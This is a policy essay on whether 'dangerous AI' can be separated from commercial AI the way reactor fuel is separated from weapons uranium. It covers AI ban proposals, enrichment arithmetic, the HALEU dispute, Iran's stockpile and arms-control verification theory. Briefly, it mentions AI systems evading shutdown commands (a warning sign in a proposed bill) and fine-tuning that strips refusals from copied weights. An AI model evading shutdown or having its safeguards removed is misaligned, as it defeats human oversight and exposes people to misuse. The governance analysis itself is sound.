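# Is Dangerous AI a Separate Kind of System from Commercial Frontier AI?

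## What is being asked, and what answers have been given?

Nuclear technology and artificial intelligence (AI) both have civilian and military uses. States can tell these uses apart for uranium by measuring the share of the isotope uranium-235, which enrichment raises to a few per cent for most reactor fuel and to about 90% for weapons. An inspector who measures a sample learns a good deal about what its owner can do with it. In recent years, researchers, company heads and officials have proposed AI rules modelled on nuclear ones, including an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. These proposals raise the question of what two states would be agreeing not to build if they agreed not to build "dangerous AI". For uranium, the equivalent question can be answered with an enrichment level.

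Recent diplomacy between the United States and China leaves open whether dangerous AI is a separate kind of system. In September 2026 the two countries announced talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) carries both official texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is President Trump's new name for AI of every sort, and the texts otherwise nearly match. Neither specifies a kind of system. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that in November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to VOA's *US, China leaders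 agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. Even if it were written down, it would limit what commanders do with a system and leave both states free to build any model.

Anyone who wants to ban a kind of AI has to describe it. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarize the bill they introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, a report for the Associated Press, Cappelletti (2026) described the first test as exceeding human ability and did not mention matching it. A whole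 generation of products could match human performance without exceeding it, and so meet the bill's test but not the one Cappelletti described.

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" systems, which The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes as those whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It would forbid systems with certain warning signs, which the Hong Kong outlet HK01 lists in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* as evading shutdown commands, unauthorised cyberattacks, help with designing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and recursive self-improvement. So one bill draws lines based on measured ability, the size of the training effort, independence from human control, skill at AI research and skill at weapons design. As TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*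 points out, the drafting problem is that regulators would have to decide when improvement across many abilities becomes unacceptable. The bill never left committee, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January.

### Models, weights and systems

A modern AI model consists of an architecture, which is a plan for a calculation, and weights, a very large set of numbers used in that calculation. During training, computers run enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the model and adjust the weights to improve its output. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a study of how governments might regulate AI through its hardware, lists the technical ingredients of AI as data, algorithms and processing power, or compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to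 train a model. Training a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the best performance of its time, occupies thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre.

Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, and its weights are a file that can be copied. Anyone who obtains a copy can run or alter the model without repeating the original training. The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data or tasks. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a raw model into a helpful assistant and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune the model again to remove those refusals.

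Customers rarely use a model on its own. They use a system that combines the model with an interface, other software, tools such as a web browser, and permissions that determine what it can access. The safeguards that limit what users can get out of a model are partly in its weights (trained refusals) and partly in the surrounding system (filters on questions and answers, monitoring, and rules about who may have an account).

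Lawyers and regulators have not consistently distinguished AI "models" from AI "systems". Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 legal, technical and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of a model, and the boundary between the two was often ambiguous. Two of their cases show why the boundary matters. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce the material. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over its use of personal data, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. That remedy did not address any personal data the model's weights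 had absorbed.

The same ambiguity runs through the debate on dangerous AI. Suppose a company sells a chat service to the public and supplies an intelligence agency with the same model, without the filters and with access to secret databases. The two systems differ a great deal, though their weights are identical. Now suppose the company fine-tunes a copy of the model to break into computer networks. The weights now differ, but both versions come from one training run, and the fine-tuning may have cost a tiny fraction as much. Or suppose a laboratory trains a new model from scratch on the genetic sequences of viruses. It uses similar algorithms and chips, but shares neither weights nor system with the chat service.

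"The same artifact" can therefore mean the same weights, the same system or the same training process, so people who agree on every fact in these examples could still disagree about whether civilian and dangerous AI are one thing. An inspector would also need different evidence for each sense. Comparing weights requires the files, while comparing systems requires access to filters, tools and permissions, which an operator can switch overnight. Training leaves larger traces, in chips and electricity, but these traces reveal less about the product. With uranium, the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material, but this shared process did not prevent a line between civilian and dangerous uranium because the line depends on the product.

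### Those who see no line

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the sharp distinction between civil and military nuclear programmes "has no analogue for AI". A country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and they hold that neither process has a peaceful purpose. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that build on this distinction. They argue that AI has no comparable step for a state to forgo. The system that helps a chemist find new drug compounds could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and a tool that writes a firm's mass emails could as easily write disinformation.

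They add that outsiders can strip a model's guardrails cheaply by fine-tuning. This differs from the claim about drugs and neurotoxins, in which a single system serves both uses without modification, because here somebody has to convert the safer version that the developer made. A person could accept either claim and reject the other. The two writers still accept that governments can limit who has the chips to train the most advanced models. They also want states to restrict conduct, as the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres but not the ships themselves.

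Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, goes further. He compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions that bear on arms control. On dual use, he rates nuclear technology as separable, by enrichment, and AI as inseparable. He writes that AI research is "completely inseparable between civilian and military applications" because the same models, training techniques and hardware serve both, which is a claim of sameness in all three senses. He concludes that a state could stop military AI only by also stopping economic AI, and that no state would accept the resulting loss of productivity. The paper is preliminary, and its single author discloses that he wrote it with AI assistance. He argues from common ingredients without comparing particular civilian and military systems, so his support for "completely" is weaker than the word suggests.

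In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a commentary for the magazine AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the nuclear comparison on other grounds. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the combustion engine than the bomb. They call it "not a weapon at all", though armies will put it into weapons. They also argue that AI has no ingredient that a group of suppliers could withhold the way they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced ones into China, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

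Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI differs from nuclear weapons in how its value grows. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises by degrees with performance. If that is right, there is no obvious line at which a treaty should forbid the next model. They allow that a breakthrough to superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage and so make AI binary too, although they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. They also raise a difficulty that applies even if such a line exists. If freely available models a little behind the best are good enough for most criminal and military purposes, a line drawn at the frontier would miss much of the harm.

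### Those who see one, or something like one

The nearest thing to an enrichment scale for AI comes from Sastry and colleagues, who compare the production of enriched uranium with that of AI models. Miners extract ore, processors turn it into yellowcake, and enrichment turns that into low- or high-enriched uranium. In AI, manufacturers make chips, and developers use them to train a model "below or above some level of capability". Both chains are long, expensive and open to monitoring. In this comparison, a chip is like a centrifuge, a data centre is like an enrichment plant, and a highly capable model is like bomb material. The comparison does not establish what level of capability corresponds to 90% enrichment.

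The same study also describes where the comparison fails. Enriched uranium has few uses, so an inspector can infer something about intent from enrichment, whereas a highly capable model has many uses. Chips emit no radiation for a border guard to detect. Nuclear history also has no parallel to the release of weights. Bomb designs have leaked without giving their readers a bomb, because the material remained hard to make, but somebody with moderate skill who downloads a model's weights skips the hard part. The comparison has kept its appeal despite these limits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes AI versions of the International Atomic Energy Agency and of the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

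Others think a dangerous kind of AI exists and that people could recognise it, but they disagree about what distinguishes it. Some point to autonomy, the ability to pursue goals with little human direction, which would include the shutdown-evading systems in the bill by Sanders and Casar. Some point to the ability to do AI research, because a system that can design its own successors might set off progress that no rival could match. Others point to specialisation. Sastry and colleagues warn that models with a narrow purpose, such as a military one, may be dangerous even though their training took little compute. Limits on training compute would not cover such models, but they would at least be different systems from a commercial chatbot.

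*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a literature review, covers one work that adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction to AI. States would deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to attack critical AI infrastructure. A state making this threat has to be able to distinguish a rival's bid for dominance from its commercial product development, so this form of deterrence depends on some feature that separates the two.

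### What the nuclear comparison is for

Hatz collected 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a transformative technology, security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Her main finding is that most of what writers get from the comparison does not depend on the two technologies being alike. They get a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, as well as warnings such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union saw that plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The comparison also makes bold ideas discussable, since serious people once discussed equally bold ones.

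The first of these uses is easy to find in current work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relies mainly on the analogy with nuclear arms control because deterrence gives AI researchers shared intuitions to start from, though no historical analogy fits AI exactly.

Hatz included a work only if it drew explicitly on the nuclear domain for insights about AI, so her 43 works come from people who already thought that nuclear history had something to teach. Her finding also doesn't settle whether dangerous AI is a separate kind of system, because a comparison can supply vocabulary and warnings whether or not AI has anything like an enrichment level. Several of the works do bear directly on that question. One argues that checking compliance may be manageable if inspectors concentrate on hardware. Another, by Hickey, draws on the Intermediate-Range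 Nuclear Forces Treaty, the American-Soviet ban on a class of missiles, and argues that verification will require better technical means of telling permitted AI systems from restricted ones. On that view, engineers and negotiators would partly create the line between the two, and its absence from today's models would not prove that none is possible.

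## How sharp is the line between reactor fuel and weapons uranium?

The line between reactor fuel and weapons uranium is also partly the work of engineers and negotiators. Physics sets part of it, because uranium below a certain enrichment cannot explode in any quantity. But the 20% limit that inspectors use dates from a 1954 compromise between the risk of exporting uranium and the performance of research reactors, and specialists still dispute whether it is in the right place.

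Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, whose nuclei split readily when a neutron hits them, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, whose nuclei mostly do not. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to use the difference in weight. Modern plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, each of which passes on gas slightly richer in uranium-235 than it received. Many centrifuges connected in stages produce an enriched stream and a depleted one called the tails.

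Fuel for commercial power reactors usually contains 3 to 5% uranium-235. Iran's reactor at Bushehr runs on Russian fuel at 4.5%, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Many research reactors, which produce neutrons for experiments and medical isotopes, use fuel at or just below 20%. The IAEA calls uranium below 20% low-enriched (LEU) and uranium at 20% or above highly enriched (HEU). Iran has produced uranium at 60%, which is HEU, as is weapons-grade uranium at about 90%.

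### Why a chain reaction needs so much more material at low enrichment

A splitting nucleus releases two or three neutrons. For a chain reaction to continue, at least one of them, on average, has to split another nucleus. The others escape through the surface of the material or run into uranium-238, which absorbs some and slows the rest.

As the share of uranium-235 falls, a neutron has to travel farther before it meets a nucleus that will split, and more neutrons are lost on the way. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, because it has less surface for its volume. But size does not reduce absorption, which takes a growing share of the neutrons as the share of uranium-238 rises. The two losses compound, so the amount of material needed for a chain reaction rises much faster than the enrichment falls. Below some enrichment, absorption alone removes too many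 neutrons for any amount of material to sustain a chain reaction.

Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), five specialists in nuclear engineering and arms control writing in *Science*, put the minimum enrichment for a nuclear weapon at around 6% uranium-235. Ordinary power reactors can run on fuel below that level because their water slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more easily. A reaction that relies on slowed neutrons cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Just above 6%, a weapon would still need a prohibitively large amount of uranium. That amount falls steeply as enrichment rises, but no particular percentage above 6% marks a sharp change.

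### How much of the work is already in reactor fuel?

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work. The measure uses a value function, which gives a number to each concentration *x* of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture and grows as the mixture becomes purer in either isotope. The work a plant does is the total value of what comes out minus the value of what went in, with each multiplied by its weight:

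S = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F)

P, T and F are the weights of the product, tails and feed. Physicists chose this function because it makes a centrifuge's separative work per day roughly the same at any concentration, so the work of different stages can be added together.

Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of 90% material from natural uranium, at 0.711%, with tails of 0.3%. The same amount of uranium-235 must go in as comes out, so the plant needs (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kg of natural uranium, and discards about 217 kg. The three values are V(0.90) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869. The work is then 1.758 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869), or about 193 units.

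If the plant stops at 4.5%, the level of Bushehr's fuel, the same formula gives 6.23 units of work for each kilogram. Making one kilogram of 90% material from this fuel, again with 0.3% tails, takes 21.4 kg of it. Producing that much fuel already took 133 units of work, or 69% of the 193 units. The same calculation at 20% and 60% gives the other rows of the table. The last column is for a plant that needs a full year to make a fixed amount of 90% material from natural uranium.

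| Starting material | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done (units) | Share of total work | Time left in the same plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 218 | 0 | 0% | 365 days |
| 4.5% | 21.4 | 133 | 69% | 113 days |
| 20% | 4.6 | 174 | 90% | 35 days |
| 60% | 1.5 | 188 | 98% | 9 days |

A cruder count, which ignores the uranium-235 that later stages lose to their tails, gives 65%, 89% and 97%, so the pattern depends little on the counting method. Although 4.5% seems a long way from 90%, most of the work is complete by the time enrichment reaches 4.5%, because most of the effort goes into removing uranium-238 while there is still a great deal left. By that point the plant has already discarded nine-tenths of the original uranium, as the column of weights shows.

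The last column shows how breakout time varies, meaning the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, not counting the work of building the bomb. It depends on the number and quality of the state's centrifuges and on the material it starts with, so a state can shorten it without adding centrifuges by building up a stock of uranium enriched to 20% or 60%. The figures in the table ignore any delay in rearranging the centrifuges for a new task, so they illustrate proportions and do not forecast what a particular country could do.

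Reactor fuel and weapons uranium lie on one continuous scale of enrichment effort, and making the fuel takes more than two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Reaching the IAEA's 20% limit takes nine-tenths of that work, so the limit is useful for reasons other than marking where the hard part begins.

### How 20% became the limit

The number comes from US plans to export research reactors. Brown and Glaser (2016), in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, traced it to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. President Eisenhower had offered to share nuclear technology for peaceful uses in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953. Exporting research reactors would fulfill that offer and give American firms a foothold in the later market for power reactors. In August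 1954 the National Security Council directed that the fuel for these exports be "of less than weapons grade", and Hafstad pointed out that nobody had officially defined weapons grade.

Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, had advised that uranium enriched to 10% was unsuitable for any practical weapon, and Hafstad considered it safe in any quantity. He thought making a weapon from 20% material would take "the utmost ingenuity" but did not rule it out, so he recommended that no country hold more than a set total of uranium between 10 and 20%. He allowed enrichment as high as 20% for the sake of the reactors. American research reactors ran on 93% fuel, and a version with 20% fuel would need only 20 to 25% more uranium-235, cost little more and be almost as useful.

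Hafstad's limit on quantity did not last. He had assumed that most customers would want very low-power reactors and could manage with 10% fuel if necessary. Instead, many bought larger reactors and wanted the full 20%, and the core of just one of these could come close to the limit for a whole country. In 1958 the United States dropped the enrichment limit too and began exporting weapons-grade uranium. By 1978 it had shipped almost 18 tons of HEU as research reactor fuel. The Soviet Union was also using reactors to win allies, and between them the two powers supplied reactors fuelled with weapons-grade uranium to about forty states without nuclear weapons, according to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability*. (IPFM is the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of arms control specialists.)

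India's first nuclear test, in 1974, revived concern about proliferation, and the 20% limit returned for new exports. In 1978 the United States began a programme to develop research reactor fuels enriched to below 20%. After the attacks of September 2001, it worked with Russia to convert the reactors that both countries had exported. By then, an international study led by the IAEA had described 20% as a "fully adequate isotopic barrier" to use in weapons. The IAEA now classes uranium below 20% as material that nobody can make into an explosive without enriching it further or transmuting it into another element. As Brown and Glaser observe, this does not entirely agree with the 1954 analysis, in which the safety of 20% fuel depended on how much of it a country held, a condition that governments forgot when they kept the limit.

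The 20% limit is easier to defend than its history suggests. Uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can also be used in bombs, so fuel with less uranium-235 can leave more plutonium behind. Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, estimated the combined risk from the uranium and the plutonium for fuels from slightly enriched to weapons-grade. His results supported a limit just under 20%, and he used them to oppose proposals for new research reactors with fuel between 20 and 50%. But his analysis covers research reactors, and the argument here is mostly about power reactors.

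### The dispute over 10 to 20% fuel

Hafstad's forgotten condition mattered little for decades, because few reactors other than research reactors used fuel enriched to between 10 and 20%. Designers of small and advanced power reactors now want this fuel, called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), and most of them favour 19.75%. Some very small reactors cannot start without it, and others are easier to design with the extra uranium-235. The US government is paying for much of the development. Kemp and colleagues count $2.72 billion from Congress to subsidise private production of LEU, including HALEU, on top of $700 million that the Inflation Reduction Act had already provided for HALEU supplies.

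"The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium" recommends limiting power reactor fuel to 10 to 12% enrichment. It estimates that uranium above about 12% could be used in a practical weapon without further enrichment, and that the new reactors would have much larger cores than the research reactors for which the old rules were written. If high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) became an ordinary fuel, a country with a stock of it could be "only days away from a bomb", and governments would lose the sharp distinction between peaceful and military programmes. The paper also recommends stronger protection for any large stock above the new limit. Present standards for HALEU aim to detect a theft early, whereas those for plutonium and weapons-usable highly enriched uranium aim to prevent it.

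Kemp and colleagues are concerned with states and thieves who would not need centrifuges. The table covers a different worry, that a state with centrifuges could enrich 20% fuel to 90% with a tenth of the original work, and nobody disputes that arithmetic.

Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, think that Kemp and colleagues exaggerate the risk. They object that the estimate applies a simple formula outside the conditions for which physicists derived it. Kemp and colleagues also cite 1984 congressional testimony by J. Carson Mark, who once led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, as confirmation that uranium is usable in weapons down to 10% enrichment. Cosgrove and Read quote Mark more fully. He called this possible to imagine "on paper" and spoke of "quite tremendous" penalties in the design. He also warned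 against "blind black and white categorisation" of enriched uranium, which counts against treating any single percentage, including 10%, as a sharp limit.

Kemp and colleagues expect a lower limit to have only modest economic consequences, citing the proceedings of a workshop on microreactors. Cosgrove and Read also object to this, because they consider the proceedings irrelevant to other designs. Some small reactors that use heat-resistant coated fuel would become unviable. Uranium-fuelled fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons, need uranium enriched to more than 12%, so a lower limit would stop them or push them towards plutonium. Cosgrove and Read agree that a new official review is reasonable, but they do not accept that its outcome is known in advance.

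The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, replied that research reactors have run on HALEU for over 60 years without evidence of attempted diversion. It called the "days away" claim unsupported and inflammatory, and said that any change to the limit should go through the IAEA and not come from the United States alone. The 60-year record does not settle what will happen with larger stocks, because Kemp and colleagues suggest that regulators could once tolerate the 20% limit only because each research reactor held so little. The society's argument about procedure is stronger, since a limit that one country changes on its own is no longer common to all countries.

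Outsiders cannot settle the technical question, and Cosgrove and Read concede that the difficulty is nearly impossible to quantify without classified information. On 2 January 2025 Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, announced that the agency was "finalizing plans" to commission the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to study the proliferation risks. IPFM, whose co-founder Frank von Hippel is one of Kemp's co-authors, expected the study to go ahead despite the change of administration that month, but was unsure how open Hruby's successor would be to the issue. Hruby said that reactor type, quantity and the form of the fuel were important as well as enrichment, which is similar to Hafstad's original condition.

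### Iran's 60% stock

Inspectors can no longer see Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2026) puts the country's stock of gaseous enriched uranium on 13 June 2025 at 9,040.5 kg. Of this, 440.9 kg was at up to 60%, 184.1 kg at up to 20%, 6,024.4 kg at up to 5% and 2,391.1 kg at up to 2%. The 60% material was less than 5% of the weight but accounted for about half of the separative work in the stock, calculated with the value function and assuming 0.3% tails and that each batch was at the top of its range.

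Iran is the only party to the 1968 non-proliferation treaty without nuclear weapons to have produced and accumulated uranium enriched to 60%. It has long insisted that its programme is peaceful. Liechtenstein (2026), in *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, called 60% a short technical step from the 90% of weapons grade, which is consistent with only 2% of the enrichment work remaining.

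The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of a significant quantity of HEU within one month. It stopped its checks in Iran on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing the country's nuclear facilities, and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw its inspectors. Iran signed an agreement on new inspection procedures that September and declared it terminated in November. Inspectors returned to undamaged sites, but by February 2026 they had not entered any of the bombed ones. The IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, and asked for access to check the inventory.

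The position had not improved by late 2026. Another war had begun on 28 February. In September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The same article reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg of the 60% material remains at one site, though it is unclear how much survived the bombing in total. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In its report of 13 November, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material.

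The IAEA also found in November that it knew neither the exact location of an Iranian enrichment plant at Isfahan nor whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing started. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reported that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn military strikes. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi has ruled out sending the stock abroad, although he told an Iranian newspaper that "a formula can be found", according to JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile*.

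Uranium enriched to 60% differs as much from reactor fuel as it did in June 2025, and anyone who measured a sample would learn the same things from it. But governments no longer get regular measurements, so they cannot tell whether Iran's material is still at 60%, and their estimates of breakout time depend on a guess about how many centrifuges Iran can still run.

### What makes the line work

The official limit has worked even though it is a compromise along a continuous range of effort. This is partly because a weapon becomes steeply harder to make as enrichment falls, so the limit did not have to be exact. Ordinary reactor fuel is below the floor of about 6%, and weapons-grade material is far above it. Even critics of the present limit acknowledge that a weapon made from uranium enriched to between 10 and 20% would be large and awkward. Negotiators could therefore have set the limit at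 12% or 20% and still separated the fuel in nearly all power stations from the material in bombs. HALEU matters because it would put large amounts of civilian fuel in the gap between the two, which used to be almost empty.

Enrichment is also a single physical quantity, so two laboratories that measure the same sample should get the same percentage, regardless of where the owner made it or what the owner intends. This is especially useful because enrichment plants look much alike whatever their purpose. With frequent measurement, the time needed to finish enriching uranium for a bomb serves as warning time. The 2015 agreement with Iran deliberately capped enrichment at 3.67%, well below the IAEA's 20% threshold and even below the fuel in Iran's own power reactor, so that more work would remain if Iran chose to make a bomb.

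Finally, the line depends on agreement about the number. Physics did not require it to be 20%, and for two decades the United States exported uranium above its own limit when doing so helped its alliances. But once inspectors, exporters and reactor builders had based their rules on the same percentage, a government that went above it had to explain why to all of them.

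## What makes a line between civilian and military technology usable?

Many technologies, including uranium, have both civilian and military uses. States have agreed to limit the military versions of some, such as warships and long-range missiles, but have repeatedly failed to agree on others. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that features of the technologies partly explain why.

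Their explanation starts from a problem that every arms control agreement has to solve. A state will not trust an agreement unless it can find out whether the other side is cheating, but inspectors who look for cheating may also learn how to attack the other side's forces or copy its industry. An agreement is therefore possible only if some form of monitoring reveals enough to detect cheating without giving away too much else.

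### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It has four attributes:

- Physical characteristics are features such as size and shape. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, whereas some germs with both medical and military uses are microscopic.
- The development pathway is the equipment and methods needed to make the technology. Observers learn more when the military version needs its own.
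- The deployment pattern is where and how the owner keeps and operates it.
- The speed of conversion is how quickly the owner could turn a civilian version into a military one. A slow conversion gives other states time to notice.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap. Inspectors of a niche technology see little beyond the technology itself, but inspections of a highly integrated one can reveal much more. For example, inspectors checking that a commercial factory made no armed drones would also learn how many other drones the country could build in a war, and perhaps how its best commercial models work.

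Vaynman and Volpe rate each technology high or low on both dimensions, which gives four combinations.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Niche | Best prospects: states can detect cheating easily, and inspections reveal little else (long-range missiles since 1970) | Modest prospects: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them (nuclear material production) |
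| Highly integrated | Modest prospects: inspections would reveal too much, but states can watch from outside or restrict them (warships) | "Dead zone": states need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them (anti-satellite weapons) |

They tested this scheme on 24 technologies, which included every kind of weapon or weapon platform that met their definition, and checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Some technologies changed character over time and count as more than one episode, so the study has 29 episodes. Drones, for example, moved into the dead zone around 2006, as cheap commercial models spread. For each episode, they recorded whether states tried to agree on limits, what they agreed and how they monitored it.

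They rate the support for their theory as strong in 23 episodes, moderate in one and neutral in five, but the same two people rated the technologies and judged the support. The dead zone contains five episodes and only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification. The theory is less precise about niche technologies whose civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish. They count both a failed attempt to limit missiles in the 1960s and the successful treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons as strong support for the same prediction. The theory therefore explains repeated failure in the dead zone better than it predicts success elsewhere.

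States may also agree to allow inspections but never use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the study counts as a success for intrusive verification, authorises "challenge inspections", but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that none has ever been carried out.

### Missiles, satellites and nuclear plants

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Rockets that carried satellites were hard to tell from those that carried warheads, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. The United States had also launched early Mercury space capsules on modified missiles. To verify a freeze, the Americans wanted each side to declare its missile and space rocket factories, announce every launch and let inspectors examine the vehicle beforehand. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that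 inspections of their own factories would be in their interest.

By the early 1970s, space rockets and military missiles had diverged. Space rockets had grown larger, still burned liquid fuel and stood for days on well-known launch pads. Military missiles had moved into hardened underground silos, and later onto mobile launchers as well. In a 1971 estimate, US intelligence easily distinguished the two programmes. In the SALT negotiations, which led to limits on both superpowers' missile forces, the United States stopped demanding inspections.

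Other scholars give more credit to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence had already located the main Soviet space facilities by 1962 and still could not separate the space programme from the missile programme. But they acknowledge in their online appendix that better satellites made the differences easier to observe, so the satellites and the move to missile silos probably both helped. The superpowers put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, and the clearer distinction was a by-product. That distinction could fade, since China and Iran have launched satellites from mobile launchers, and Iran has tested a satellite rocket that burns solid fuel, as most ballistic missiles do.

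Civilian and military space technology became harder to tell apart. In the 1960s analysts could identify the purpose of most satellites, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit but did not provide for verification. During the 1970s both superpowers developed spacecraft that could approach and dock with other objects. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. During the same period, armed forces and commercial firms came to depend on satellites, so inspections would have revealed more sensitive information.

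The superpowers tried and failed to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the limits to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that the United States would never use it as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might create an "unacceptable risk" by disclosing information.

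Worsening relations between the superpowers do not alone explain why they could agree on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons. The anti-satellite talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the two sides signed a missile agreement in June of that year. They also agreed on detailed missile inspections in 1987, while the last anti-satellite talks were failing.

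Vaynman and Volpe consider nuclear technology hard to distinguish on all four attributes, the most surprising rating in the study. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, which weakens the more common view, taken by Dasdan, that enrichment separates the two uses. A country can master enrichment openly, for peaceful reasons, and do nothing outside a civilian programme until it starts to build a weapon. The CIA warned in 1957 that a country with a large civilian programme would need "relatively little investment" to begin a military one.

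The appendix claims there is "no technical basis to draw a boundary" between civil and military applications. That is too strong for uranium itself, but more accurate for the plants and for plutonium, which can fuel some reactors as well as bombs. The line is in the material, which outsiders cannot see from outside the building. In 1967 a senior American official wrote that governments could often locate nuclear facilities on their own but usually could not determine what went on inside them without inspection.

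The nuclear line therefore works only if states let inspectors in. They have mostly been willing because nuclear technology is niche, and an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about the country's army or the rest of its industry. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but only nuclear ones. Inspections could also benefit West Germany, since Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could check that the country was not building a bomb.

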